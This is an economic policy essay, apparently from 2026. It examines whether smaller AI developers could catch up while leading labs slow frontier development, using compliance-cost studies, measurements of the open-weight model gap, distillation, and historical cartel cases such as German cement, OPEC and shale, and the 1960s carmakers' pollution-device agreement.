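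Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that only wealthy companies could afford the independent testing Amodei wants and that a ten-person startup could not support a complex compliance framework. He is right about what such a startup could afford, but it would almost certainly fall below both the revenue and the research-spending thresholds in Anthropic's proposal. His objection applies better to the newcomer with $1.5 billion to spend and no revenue, though that company could afford $5 million. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay Miller criticizes, Amodei warns that safety laws written too early can create "pointless or low-value compliance requirements", but he thinks the risks are now clear enough to avoid this.

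### What other industries' rules did to small firms

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated how much employers across the economy paid for compliance work, using data on the jobs in US workplaces from 2002 to 2014 and the tasks each job involves. The average was 1.34 percent of wages. The share was highest in workplaces with around 500 employees and lower in both smaller and larger ones. One likely reason is that many rules exempt small employers, while large ones can spread the cost of a compliance department over more staff.

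If AI follows the same pattern, the rules would burden a medium-sized developer such as Mistral more than either a tiny startup or OpenAI. The study's percentages are a poor guide to AI developers' costs, though, because they are based only on wages, and AI developers also spend heavily on chips. An AI company with 500 employees may also earn far more than an ordinary company of that size.

Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), shows what can happen without a generous threshold. It took effect in May 2018 and applies to small companies as well as large ones, with only narrow exemptions. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law caused about a third of the available apps to disappear and that the number of new apps entering the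 store fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimate that the law reduces both app use and the value of apps to users by about a third in the long run.

Since the law affected apps around the world, the study relies largely on comparing the store before and after the change, and other events at the time may explain part of the drop. Many of the apps were also free products with few users, which a developer would abandon rather than spend a week on paperwork. A company that has spent $100 million on a model won't give up so easily, so the result is more relevant to application startups. If a slowdown law imposed duties on every company that offers an AI product, many small products could vanish and new ones might never appear, but none of the rules in the table would apply that broadly.

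*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracks which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent. Google's and Facebook's services accounted for much of the increase. By the end of 2018 the overall changes had faded, though concentration among advertising suppliers remained higher.

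In this case, customers' choices hurt the smaller suppliers. A website could share legal responsibility for what its suppliers did with personal data, so a famous supplier may have seemed safer. A bank choosing an AI model might reason the same way. Even if the law exempted a smaller developer from audits, the bank might prefer a leading developer with an auditor's report, and the exemption would put the smaller developer at a disadvantage in sales. The parallel is closest where customers would be liable for an AI system's mistakes. The effect faded, which suggests that smaller suppliers can recover once customers understand the rules, if they survive until then.

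Rules can also cause delays, which cost money even if the paperwork is cheap. In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, Ariel Dora Stern (2017) studied US approval of high-risk medical devices. The first device of a new type spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in review than later devices of the same type. She estimates that such a delay adds at least 7 percent to the cost of bringing a device to market. Small companies were less likely to be first with a new type of device, perhaps because they were least able to bear the cost of waiting.

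For AI, the closest parallel is a rule that lets an agency hold back a model, as Anthropic and Amodei propose. If reviewers took longest over capabilities they had never seen, the leaders would usually wait longest, and followers would benefit from the reviewers' experience. A small developer with an unusual design would be worst off. If it spent $3 million a month, a wait of 7.2 months would cost it almost $22 million, far more than the audit. AI models also become outdated much faster than medical devices, so such a delay could take up most of a model's commercial life. Stern found that approval became considerably faster once the regulator had published objective guidelines for a type of device. Publishing clear tests in advance might therefore help a small AI developer more than a discount on fees.

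### Open-weight developers cannot recall a model

A company that serves a model from its own computers can withdraw it, add a filter or close a customer's account. An open-weight developer cannot do any of this once people have copied the model, so it may be unable to obey a rule that a company hosting its own model could easily follow.

Existing laws mostly avoid the problem because they require developers to provide information rather than control their models. The EU exempts open-weight developers from some documentation duties unless their models pose systemic risk. SB 53 has no special rule for open-weight developers, but they can meet its reporting duties without being able to recall a model.

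Anthropic's proposal would go further. In extreme cases, an agency could require a developer to restrict access to models already in use. It could also prohibit a developer from releasing further models until the developer had corrected a violation, such as having a deployed model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. An open-weight developer might be unable to correct that violation, so the prohibition could become permanent. Anthropic includes safeguards, such as requiring the agency to go to court, but they don't solve this problem. The proposal would also be hard to enforce against a Chinese developer whose weights Americans could still download. It could therefore restrain Meta or Mistral while leaving DeepSeek's models in circulation.

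Legislators could give open-weight developers a safe harbor, which would protect them from penalties if they met certain conditions. California considered a limited version in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. State senator Scott Wiener amended the bill so that this duty covered only models still under the developer's control, but the governor vetoed it. A slowdown law could include a similar provision, requiring developers to test a model before publishing its weights and then exempting them from any later order to withdraw the weights. This would protect smaller open-weight developers but carry some safety risk, because no one could undo the release if the tests were wrong.

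The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* uses the same term for something different. It proposes antitrust protection for leading developers that cooperate on security, provided they regularly publish the weights of capable models that have passed independent risk evaluations. Everyone else could then use those models. The institute expects competition among the companies that host them to push prices toward the cost of computing.

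Application startups could build cheaply on the published models without the risk of being cut off later. Smaller developers could build on them too, but would also have to compete with them. Suppose each leader published its weights 12 months after a model's first release. A developer 9 months behind the leaders could still sell something better than the free model, but one 15 months behind could not. This pressure would increase during a slowdown. If the leaders released nothing new for a year while the publication schedule continued, their best models would be free by the end of that year, and a smaller developer would have to match the frontier to charge for its own model.

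## Whether smaller developers could catch up while the leaders slow

An exemption lets a smaller developer keep working at full speed, but it doesn't provide the chips, money or knowledge the developer would need. In an earlier example, a follower six months behind the leaders caught up in a year because it kept its normal pace while they halved theirs. Whether a real follower could do the same depends first on how far behind it starts.

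### How far behind the followers are

The best measurements of the gap concern open-weight models. Epoch AI, which combines many test results into a single score, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight model had trailed the best closed model by an average of four months since January. From January 2023 to October 2025, the average was three months.

For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better. The gap is the time since that date. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, scored 153.5, so by score alone Kimi was at least five months behind. The gap then grew by a day every day until a better open-weight model came out.

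The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates them many times from random selections of the test results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if the model scores higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. This test is generous, and the average gap would be six months if Epoch instead required a higher score outright.

The gap is probably closer to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch also warns that open-weight developers seem to tune their models more aggressively to public tests, and that leading developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may arise because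 hosting companies run the open models poorly during private tests.

The gap also varies by task. In July, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, released its first public estimate of the gap in hacking ability. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the estimate put open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from a range of six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later results of six to seven months for hacking and about seven months for understanding photographs of furniture assembly.

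A developer can match one leading model soon after its release and still be far behind the best one. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had matched a version of GPT only 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used for the comparison, while Anthropic's Fable 5 already scored 60.

All these figures are for the best open-weight model at the time, so a typical smaller developer is further behind. Meta, which has far more chips than most followers, has been closer to the leaders. Its Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch's index in April, roughly the same as models Anthropic and OpenAI had released two months earlier.

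### Independent followers and copying followers

Suppose a follower is six months behind, and the leaders slow to half their normal pace. An independent follower makes its own discoveries, so the leaders' slowdown doesn't affect its speed. A copying follower studies the leaders' models and published methods to reproduce what they had six months earlier. The table measures progress in months at the normal pace, counting from the leaders' position when the slowdown begins.

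| Months since the slowdown began | Leaders | Independent follower | Copying follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −3 | −3 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The independent follower catches up after 12 months. The copying follower narrows the gap to three months' worth of normal progress but gets no closer, because it is copying leaders who move at half speed. When the leaders return to their normal pace, the gap widens again, reaching six months' worth of progress after half a year.

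The two followers make identical progress for the first six months because the copying follower is still copying what the leaders achieved before they slowed down. A slowdown shorter than the copying delay would therefore help both equally, and an observer couldn't tell from the gap alone which kind of follower was catching up.

If the leaders stopped completely, both followers would catch up after six months. The independent follower would then overtake the leaders, but the copying follower would have nothing left to copy.

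On Epoch's generous estimate of a four-month gap, an independent follower would need only eight months to catch up with leaders moving at half speed, and a follower that copies the leaders would end up two months behind. If the gap is actually eight months, both figures double.

### What followers learn from the leaders

The most direct way for a smaller developer to copy a leader is distillation. The developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This avoids much of the expensive trial and error needed to find out what good answers look like. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its R1 reasoning model, to improve several much smaller models from Alibaba and Meta.

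DeepSeek was distilling its own model, but leading developers forbid rivals to distill theirs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Bans are hard to enforce because a question asked for distillation can look like any other. A developer can detect large campaigns and close accounts, which makes copying harder and may lengthen the delay before followers match its models. If leaders used a slowdown to tighten these defenses, a follower that relies on copying could lose more from the longer delay than it gained from the leaders' slower progress. Suppose the delay grew from six months to 12 while the leaders worked at half speed. The follower would eventually be six months of normal progress behind, the same as before the slowdown.

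Followers also learn from research papers, from staff who change jobs and from seeing that something is possible. When METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the pace of research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its rivals move faster.

It is unclear how much of the followers' progress comes from copying. In Epoch's results, the gap has stayed at roughly three or four months for more than three years, although the leaders have had much more money and computing power for most of that time. Copying would produce a fixed delay like this, whereas followers working independently with fewer resources would normally fall further behind. But followers might also have kept up by using their chips more efficiently. If copying is the main reason and the leaders slowed to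 half speed, followers would get much closer to them but would not overtake them.

### Chips, money and staff

A follower may need much less computing power to match an older model than the leader used to train it. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2, compared with GPT-5's 150.0. If both estimates are right, Moonshot almost matched GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the computing power. At $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed assumed earlier, Moonshot's run would cost about $8 million and OpenAI's about $92 million.

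Besides the final training run, a developer has to pay for many experiments, most of which lead nowhere. A follower that works independently has to run more of them than one that copies, because it can't see which ideas worked for the leaders. If a chip shortage cut an independent follower to three-quarters of its normal pace, it would gain only a quarter of a month on the leaders each month and need two years to close a six-month gap. At half its normal pace, it would move no faster than the slowed leaders and would never catch up.

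A halt in training at the leading companies would free many chips, but smaller developers wouldn't necessarily get them. Leaders own some of their chips and rent others under long contracts, so they pay for them whether or not they use them. As long as customers want more than the leaders can supply, the leaders have reason to use the freed chips to serve them, which could lower the prices that smaller developers can charge. Leaders might also use the chips for experiments that the slowdown allows. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, mentions the possibility that the leaders held models back that summer partly because they had run out of computing capacity, in which case they had no spare chips to give up.

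Chips are more likely to reach other firms if the slowdown lasts long enough for leaders to cancel orders. Rental prices would then fall. A developer with $140 million to spend can rent 70 million chip-hours at $2 each, about enough for one run of 10^26 operations. At $1.50 it could rent 93 million, a third more. But rental prices also fall when manufacturers deliver new chips, so a drop wouldn't prove that a slowdown had caused it.

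Money has been less of an obstacle for a few well-known newcomers. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in 2025, when it was only months old, and released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, in July 2026. At $2 per chip-hour, $2 billion would rent enough chips for about 14 runs of 10^26 operations, if the company spent it on nothing else. However, its team included famous researchers, and a less famous team would find it harder to raise that much. A slowdown could persuade investors that challengers have a chance. It could also persuade them that AI will earn less than they had hoped, which would hurt followers more than leaders with their own revenue.

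A slowdown probably won't release many researchers for smaller firms to hire, because the leaders want time for safety work and many of the people who train models can also study how to control them. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. Some researchers who would rather build more powerful models might still leave for an exempt developer, and they would bring knowledge that a follower couldn't get by distillation.

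During a slowdown, the leaders also keep learning from how customers use their products. A follower can buy or generate other training data, but it has to win customers before it can collect usage data, and that is easier for tasks its model already does well.

### When AI speeds up the leaders' research

The calculation so far assumes that leaders and followers normally advance at the same pace. AI-assisted research may have changed that. METR examined Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November).

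The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One explanation for the difference is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier results, which would make the recent acceleration look too large. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other developers do.

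METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. He cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the results may not apply to messier work.

Suppose an independent follower still works at the old pace and is six months behind, measured at that pace. The time it needs to catch leaders who slow to half speed then depends on how fast they were going before:

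| Leaders' pace before the slowdown, compared with the follower's | Leaders' pace at half speed | Time to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 12 months |
| 1.4 | 0.7 | 20 months |
| 1.9 | 0.95 | 10 years |
| 2 | 1 | Never |

If METR's main estimate is right and the follower has not sped up at all, halving the leaders' speed would return them to their old pace, and the gap would stay the same.

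That is too pessimistic, because followers use AI for research too. They can run open-weight models on their own chips or pay for a leader's model. A limit on research use might even give them a temporary advantage. While a leader waited the 60 to 90 days set out in Amodei's draft law, a smaller developer below the threshold could buy access to the new model and use it for research from the first day. The leader could refuse to sell it for that purpose or supply a weaker version, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 for customers building their own AI.

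To catch up, smaller developers would need computing power as well as access to a good model. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), guesses that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as outside users do. A leader can assign thousands of AI agents to an experiment, while a small developer can run only a few. AI-assisted research may therefore make smaller developers' shortage of engineers less serious but their shortage of chips more serious.

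### When the leaders stop releasing but not researching

Smaller developers and their investors can see only how far they are behind the leaders' public models. Mowshowitz argues that the recent acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. Someone looking at the public models alone could still believe that the pace had hardly changed.

Suppose the leaders release nothing for nine months but continue their research, and their followers start six months behind. The table compares two cases, one in which the leaders work at the same pace as an independent follower and one in which they work 1.9 times as fast:

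| Position after nine months | Leaders at the same pace | Leaders 1.9 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Independent follower, compared with leaders' public model | 3 months ahead | 3 months ahead |
| Independent follower, compared with leaders' internal model | 6 months behind | 14 months behind |
| Copying follower, compared with leaders' public model | Level | Level |
| Copying follower, compared with leaders' internal model | 9 months behind | 17 months behind |

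An independent follower would have the best product on the market and could win many customers. But when the leaders resumed releases, it could fall from first place to 14 months behind in a day. Investors who had paid for its apparent lead would lose a lot of money, unless they knew what the leaders were doing internally.

The copying follower does worst because it can't distill a model it has no access to. After six months it has matched the last public model and has nothing new to distill. A release limit therefore gives followers time to sell their products but removes one of the main ways they improve those products. If the leaders also use their internal models to build products, the extra time may help followers less than it appears.

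Outside evaluators with access to the internal models could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how far ahead those models are. METR's assessment nearly did this for Anthropic, but redactions removed much of what a rival or investor would want to know.

### How much time the proposals would give

Short delays at the frontier give followers very little time to catch up. The forecasting group AI Futures Project modeled Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining. Lifland reports that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. During the delay, Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving existing models, then use what they learn when pretraining starts. Even if a follower gained the full three days, it would close less than 2 percent of a six-month gap.

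A wait before using each new model for research has a larger effect because it recurs. In the same model, a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

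These delays are much shorter than the ones Häggström got by adding up the waits. Gould and Bostock explain that the companies would continue their research with the best AI model they were already allowed to use, which would be only slightly weaker. But the two estimates are not independent evidence, since both come from the same model and depend on its assumptions about how fast AI will improve itself.

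A 126-day delay for the leaders would cut an independent follower's gap from six months to about two, if the follower lost no time itself. It would then be a serious rival to the leaders for many customers, though it still wouldn't have the best model. A follower that copies the leaders would gain less, because some of their delay would pass on to it. These estimates cover only the delay from the wait itself. If leaders also moved researchers and chips to safety work during the wait, as Anthropic says it is doing, followers could gain more.

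### Did smaller developers gain in the summer of 2026?

The leading companies held back several models that summer, which offers a rough test. In early August, OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model and delayed its wider release because of the model's hacking abilities (*OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns*, The Straits Times, 2026). On August 18, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, on how new safeguards would affect the pace of its work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described this as a pause in frontier training and a shift of resources toward safety.

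Three days later, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, called the previous two months a breakout period for open models. They wrote that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had driven Anthropic's revenue. They also saw competition for customers intensifying.

OpenAI's pause is unlikely to have caused the breakout. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, about three weeks before the first reports of the pause, and must have trained it even earlier. Astra's delay may have brought the new models more customers, but that would not have made them more capable.

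No good data exist on whether smaller developers won customers because of the pauses. Epoch's general estimate covers the period up to May 28, so it can't show what happened afterward. Its October estimate for hacking, six to seven months, is no smaller than AISI's July estimate of four to seven, but the two groups used different tests. A better study would compare smaller developers' monthly sales for tasks where customers were waiting for Astra with their sales for other tasks.

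A smaller developer can gain customers without catching up with the leaders. Siegler observed in August that Microsoft and Amazon, which both invest in Anthropic and OpenAI, seemed content to direct customers to whichever model suited the task and the price. If large cloud companies sell models this way, a smaller developer needs only a model that is good enough for a particular job and cheaper than the leaders'. Once its model can do that job, a slowdown at the frontier matters little for competition over that work.

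### Whether a smaller gap makes followers try harder

A narrowing gap also changes what each firm has to gain from further research. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) studied British companies' patents and found that innovation first rises with competition and then falls. The paper explains this by the distance between rivals. Firms at a similar level innovate to escape competition with each other, while a firm that is behind may give up if catching up would only bring it into intense competition with the leader.

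Suppose a firm with a clear lead earns 100 and a firm that is behind earns nothing. Two firms at the same level each earn 40 if they compete mildly on price and 10 if they compete fiercely:

| | Mild price competition | Fierce price competition |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from catching up | 40 | 10 |
| Gain from then taking the lead | 60 | 90 |

If each of the two steps costs 30, a follower that expects to succeed at both will try under either kind of competition, because it spends 60 to gain 100. But success is uncertain, and a distant follower may have to pay for more steps before it earns anything. With three more steps, the total cost would be 150, and the follower would do better to give up. A slowdown that reduced the number of steps could turn a firm that had given up into a serious challenger.

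A leader has more to gain from pulling away again when a follower is close behind. Its incentive to leave a voluntary slowdown therefore grows as the slowdown helps smaller developers catch up.

If limits at the frontier kept a follower from taking the lead, as they might under Anthropic's preferred version of pacing, the follower could gain only by catching up. If catching up costs 30, it is worthwhile when the leaders compete mildly, but not when they respond with price cuts that reduce the gain to 10.

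## What happened to outsiders when leading firms restrained themselves

The examples so far have mostly used invented numbers. Leading firms in other industries have often restrained themselves, and economists and courts have recorded what happened to some of the outsiders. The comparison with AI is loose, because most of these restraints were price-fixing schemes and none was an attempt to slow the development of an industry's main product so that safety could catch up. But the cases provide evidence of how fast outsiders expanded and what the restrained firms did to stop them.

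### How newcomers broke up cartels

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed studies of cartels ranging from nineteenth-century salt producers to modern chemical companies. The cartels lasted about five years on average, but many collapsed within a year and some survived for decades. In 19 industries with detailed case studies, new competitors were the most common cause of failure, ending just over a third of the episodes of collusion. Fewer than a tenth ended because members secretly undercut each other, which many economists had expected to make cartels fail.

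Entry is a common reason for cartels to fail, but its exact share of failures is uncertain in larger samples. In four of them, with between 23 and 71 episodes each, entry or substitute products caused 16 to 41 percent of the failures, while cheating and disagreements caused 24 to 59 percent. The samples also aren't random. Some include only cartels that prosecutors caught, and historians tend to study successful cartels because those leave more records.

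Outsiders also need time to respond, so the risk of entry grows as a cartel ages. In a study of American export cartels, which were exempt from antitrust law, a cartel in its tenth year was 28 to 48 percent more likely to dissolve than one in its fifth. AI developers can probably respond faster than mining companies, because training a model takes less time than opening a mine. But a six-week delay would end before most of them could train a new model.

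Restraint achieved little where new firms could easily enter the market. American salt producers repeatedly agreed to fix prices and limit output in the nineteenth century, sometimes with help from state regulators, and each agreement collapsed within a year or two. Distillers had the same problem and lost market share once they raised the price.

Other cartels fought newcomers. One study examined 47 attempts to enter routes that merchant shipping cartels controlled. Sometimes the cartel let the newcomer in peacefully. Otherwise it might halve its prices to the ports the newcomer served, typically for about three months. If carrying a cargo costs 80 and the normal price is 100, a newcomer that has to match a price of 50 loses 30 on every cargo, while the cartel's members can cover their losses with profits from other routes. The cartels were most successful against small newcomers with little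 money. A leading AI developer could use the same tactic by offering large discounts only to the customers a follower was trying to win.

Cartels also turned to governments for help. Potash producers obtained export tariffs, and citric acid producers sought protection from cheap imports. These cases are precedents for Andrew Ferguson's worry about companies that want both an agreement among themselves and barriers against everyone else.

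In the bromine, diamond and potash industries, cartels invited newcomers to join. A newcomer that joins a cartel benefits from the high price, and customers lose the benefit of its competition. Something similar could happen in AI if a slowdown exempted smaller developers only until they reached the frontier.

A cartel doesn't necessarily collapse when a small firm leaves or refuses to join. In a thesis on cartel membership, Havell found that small firms in large cartels were the most likely to join and leave, and that cartels where this happened more often had a lower risk of breaking down. This may be because a cartel can survive losing a small member if the large ones stay.

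### What a temporary exemption left behind

Between 1933 and 1935, the US government let industries write roughly 700 "codes of fair competition" that in effect exempted them from antitrust law. In exchange, the companies agreed to raise wages and give workers more rights. The Supreme Court then struck down the law behind the codes, but steel producers continued to cooperate. One economist concluded that the episode had taught them how to collude.

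Such an exemption didn't always work. Large pasta makers had much lower costs than small ones, so they wanted a lower price, and the industry couldn't agree on a price even when doing so was legal. Economists disagree about how widespread the lasting effects were. An early study found that industries with many firms could collude more easily after the codes ended, but a later study attributed that result to a change in which industries the data covered.

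These codes covered prices and output, which none of the AI proposals mentions. But companies that met regularly to coordinate their research could learn a lot about each other's plans and costs, and they would still have that knowledge after a slowdown ended.

Normal antitrust enforcement, by contrast, shortens cartels' lives. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011), a later study of international cartels, found that the chance of a cartel ending for any reason rose significantly after 1995, when competition authorities expanded their efforts. An antitrust exemption would remove the threat of enforcement, so customers would depend more heavily on outsiders.

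### Cement makers that paid traders not to import

Germany's cement producers ran a cartel from 1991 to 2002. The main threat to it came from cement plants in Eastern Europe, whose owners were not members and could sell to Germany through traders. According to testimony in a later lawsuit, the cartel paid some of these traders not to deal in foreign cement. To pay a trader, a member would deliver cement directly from its plant to a customer but let the trader send the invoice and keep a fee.

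Suppose a trader could earn 4 per ton by importing cement, and the cartel's margin was 20 per ton. The cartel could pay the trader 5 per ton not to import and still keep 15. The trader would earn more without handling any cement, and the foreign plant would lose a sale.

*Rent sharing to control noncartel supply in the German cement market* (Harrington, Hüschelrath and Laitenberger, 2018) tested this account. If it was true, cartel members should have used traders more often where the nearest Eastern European plant was close and where more of the region's capacity was outside the cartel's control. The data supported both predictions. This makes the testimony more credible, but the test did not measure how many imports such payments prevented.

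Other outsiders did well. *The Impact of Cartelization on Pricing Dynamics*, by Hüschelrath and Veith, analyzed about 340,000 transactions from 36 customers of German cement producers and found that producers outside the cartel also charged more than they could have in a competitive market. Economists call this umbrella pricing, because the cartel's high price shelters outsiders from competition. The data came from a company that pursues damages claims against cartels and therefore has an interest in showing that customers overpaid, but the result fits the example of the five bakeries.

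The German cartel eventually collapsed from within after one member began to cheat systematically. *The Discontent Cartel Member and Cartel Collapse* (Harrington, Hüschelrath and colleagues, 2014) argues that cartels often fix each member's share of the market, which frustrates members that expected to grow and may lead them to cheat. A slowdown that froze the ranking of AI developers could create the same problem, since a company in third place that had expected to reach first would have good reason to leave.

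Smaller AI developers might also face something like the payments to traders. A leading developer could offer a higher commission to a large cloud company that sells several developers' models, in return for steering customers to the leader's models. Nobody has reported such an arrangement as part of a slowdown, but it would let leaders hold back a smaller developer that no rule restricts.

### Shale producers that grew, then held back

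When OPEC countries cut oil production, they risk losing customers to producers elsewhere. Behar (2017) notes that Saudi Arabia has usually made most of the cuts when the market changes moderately. In 2014, its oil minister feared that if the country cut production, it would lose both market share and a good price. This happens when outsiders replace nearly all the output a cartel withdraws.

Many of those outsiders were American shale producers, which extract oil by fracturing rock and can respond to prices much faster than owners of conventional oil fields. Kilian and Patel, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, say the evidence indicates that conventional oil production does not respond to prices in the short run, so the response of world production to a higher price has depended largely on American shale. R, the measure of outsiders' ability to expand, is therefore close to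 zero in the short run for most oil producers outside OPEC.

Aastveit, Bjørnland and Gundersen (2022), in *The Price Responsiveness of Shale Producers*, studied more than 200,000 shale wells in ten states over almost two decades and found that producers respond to prices mainly by choosing when to complete a well or fracture an old one again. A company can drill a well, leave it unfinished and complete it when the price rises. An AI developer with chips installed and a model partly trained could respond in the same way. One that still had to order chips would be slower to respond, more like the owner of a conventional oil field.

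During the shale boom, Oxford Analytica's *US output will negate most of extended OPEC cuts* described the cuts as supporting the growth of OPEC's American competitors. Better drilling techniques and lower costs also helped shale producers, so the cuts explain only part of that growth.

By 2023 the response had weakened. In April, OPEC and its allies (OPEC+) announced cuts of more than 1 million barrels a day. The trader John Arnold, quoted in The Spokesman-Review, said the cuts were possible only because shale producers could not or would not grow as they had between 2016 and 2020. A fund manager described "supply discipline on both sides". These are opinions, not measurements, but they suggest a limit that the five-firm market leaves out. Outsiders need investors to fund their expansion, and investors who have lost money before may prefer dividends. A smaller AI developer could face no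 legal limits and still not grow because its investors wanted it to break even.

The restraint later ended, as newcomers would have feared. Reuters' *With output hikes, OPEC+ again targets US shale oil* (2025) reported that the group was increasing production partly to win back market share from the United States, ten years after an earlier price war. Leading AI developers could also return to full speed if slowing down lost them too many customers.

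### Pollution controls that carmakers would not buy

In the cases above, firms limited how much they sold. A restraint on technology is a closer parallel to an AI slowdown, and the best-known American case began with concerns about smog.

In 1955, the leading American carmakers and their trade association agreed to share patents and technical data on devices that reduce car pollution. The agreement also barred each of them from announcing or using a new device without the others' consent, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973). The carmakers said they could not have solved the pollution problem without cooperating.

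In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It accused them of eliminating competition in developing and installing pollution-control devices, and in buying patents from outside inventors. According to TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, one charge was that they had agreed to delay a simple $5 to $10 device by a year.

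The carmakers settled in October without admitting anything. A grand jury had already investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1969). So no court decided whether the government's account was true.

Events in California show what was at stake for outside inventors. State law required exhaust controls on new cars once a state board had approved two devices. Independent companies got there first:

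| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1964 | The board approves four devices from independent companies and none from carmakers |
| August 1964 | The carmakers announce that they will install their own systems on 1966 models |
| November 1964 | The board approves Chrysler's system |
| December 1964 | AMF, one of the four independents, has begun to cut its project's staff |
| July 1965 | The board approves systems from General Motors, Ford and American Motors |
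| September 1965 | The board restricts its approval of the independents' devices |

According to the Justice Department, the carmakers claimed that adding new controls to all 1966 models was technologically impossible and changed course only because outsiders had developed similar devices. If so, the outsiders sped up the whole industry, even though they sold almost nothing themselves.

According to the Ninth Circuit's decision in *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1979), the carmakers each turned down AMF's device for burning off exhaust pollutants in 1964, after discussing the matter together. AMF concluded that they had conspired to exclude it. It sued in 1970 and lost because it had waited too long, so the court never considered whether they had.

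The carmakers also had ordinary reasons to refuse the device. Many of the relevant documents are in the *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971), which the carmakers' lawyers compiled for the Supreme Court and which probably favors their clients. The board's staff had recommended AMF's device but noted that no one had adequate data on its performance beyond 12,000 miles. Chrysler had applied for approval of its own system in July 1963, almost a year before the board approved AMF's. When the board restricted its approvals in 1965, it explained that the state no longer required drivers to have the devices serviced every year, and that without servicing the devices might not keep meeting the standard.

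Used cars offered a second market, but regulation kept it closed. The state would require devices on used cars only after the board had approved two, and it capped the price at $65 installed. A pollution official estimated that the one approved device would cost $85 to $90. Another company might have met the price, but it hesitated to invest millions of dollars while it was the only candidate and the legislature might change the rules.

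In 1973, several states suing the carmakers conceded that their case did not involve a conspiracy against independent device makers, so although the independents lost the market, the record does not show that an illegal agreement was the cause.

AMF needed the carmakers as customers, and all of them belonged to the same agreement. A smaller AI developer such as Mistral is in a different position because it competes with the leading firms for users. AMF's closest equivalent in AI is a startup that sells monitoring software or misuse filters to the leading developers. If those developers chose their safeguards jointly and preferred their own, the startup could lose every large customer at once.

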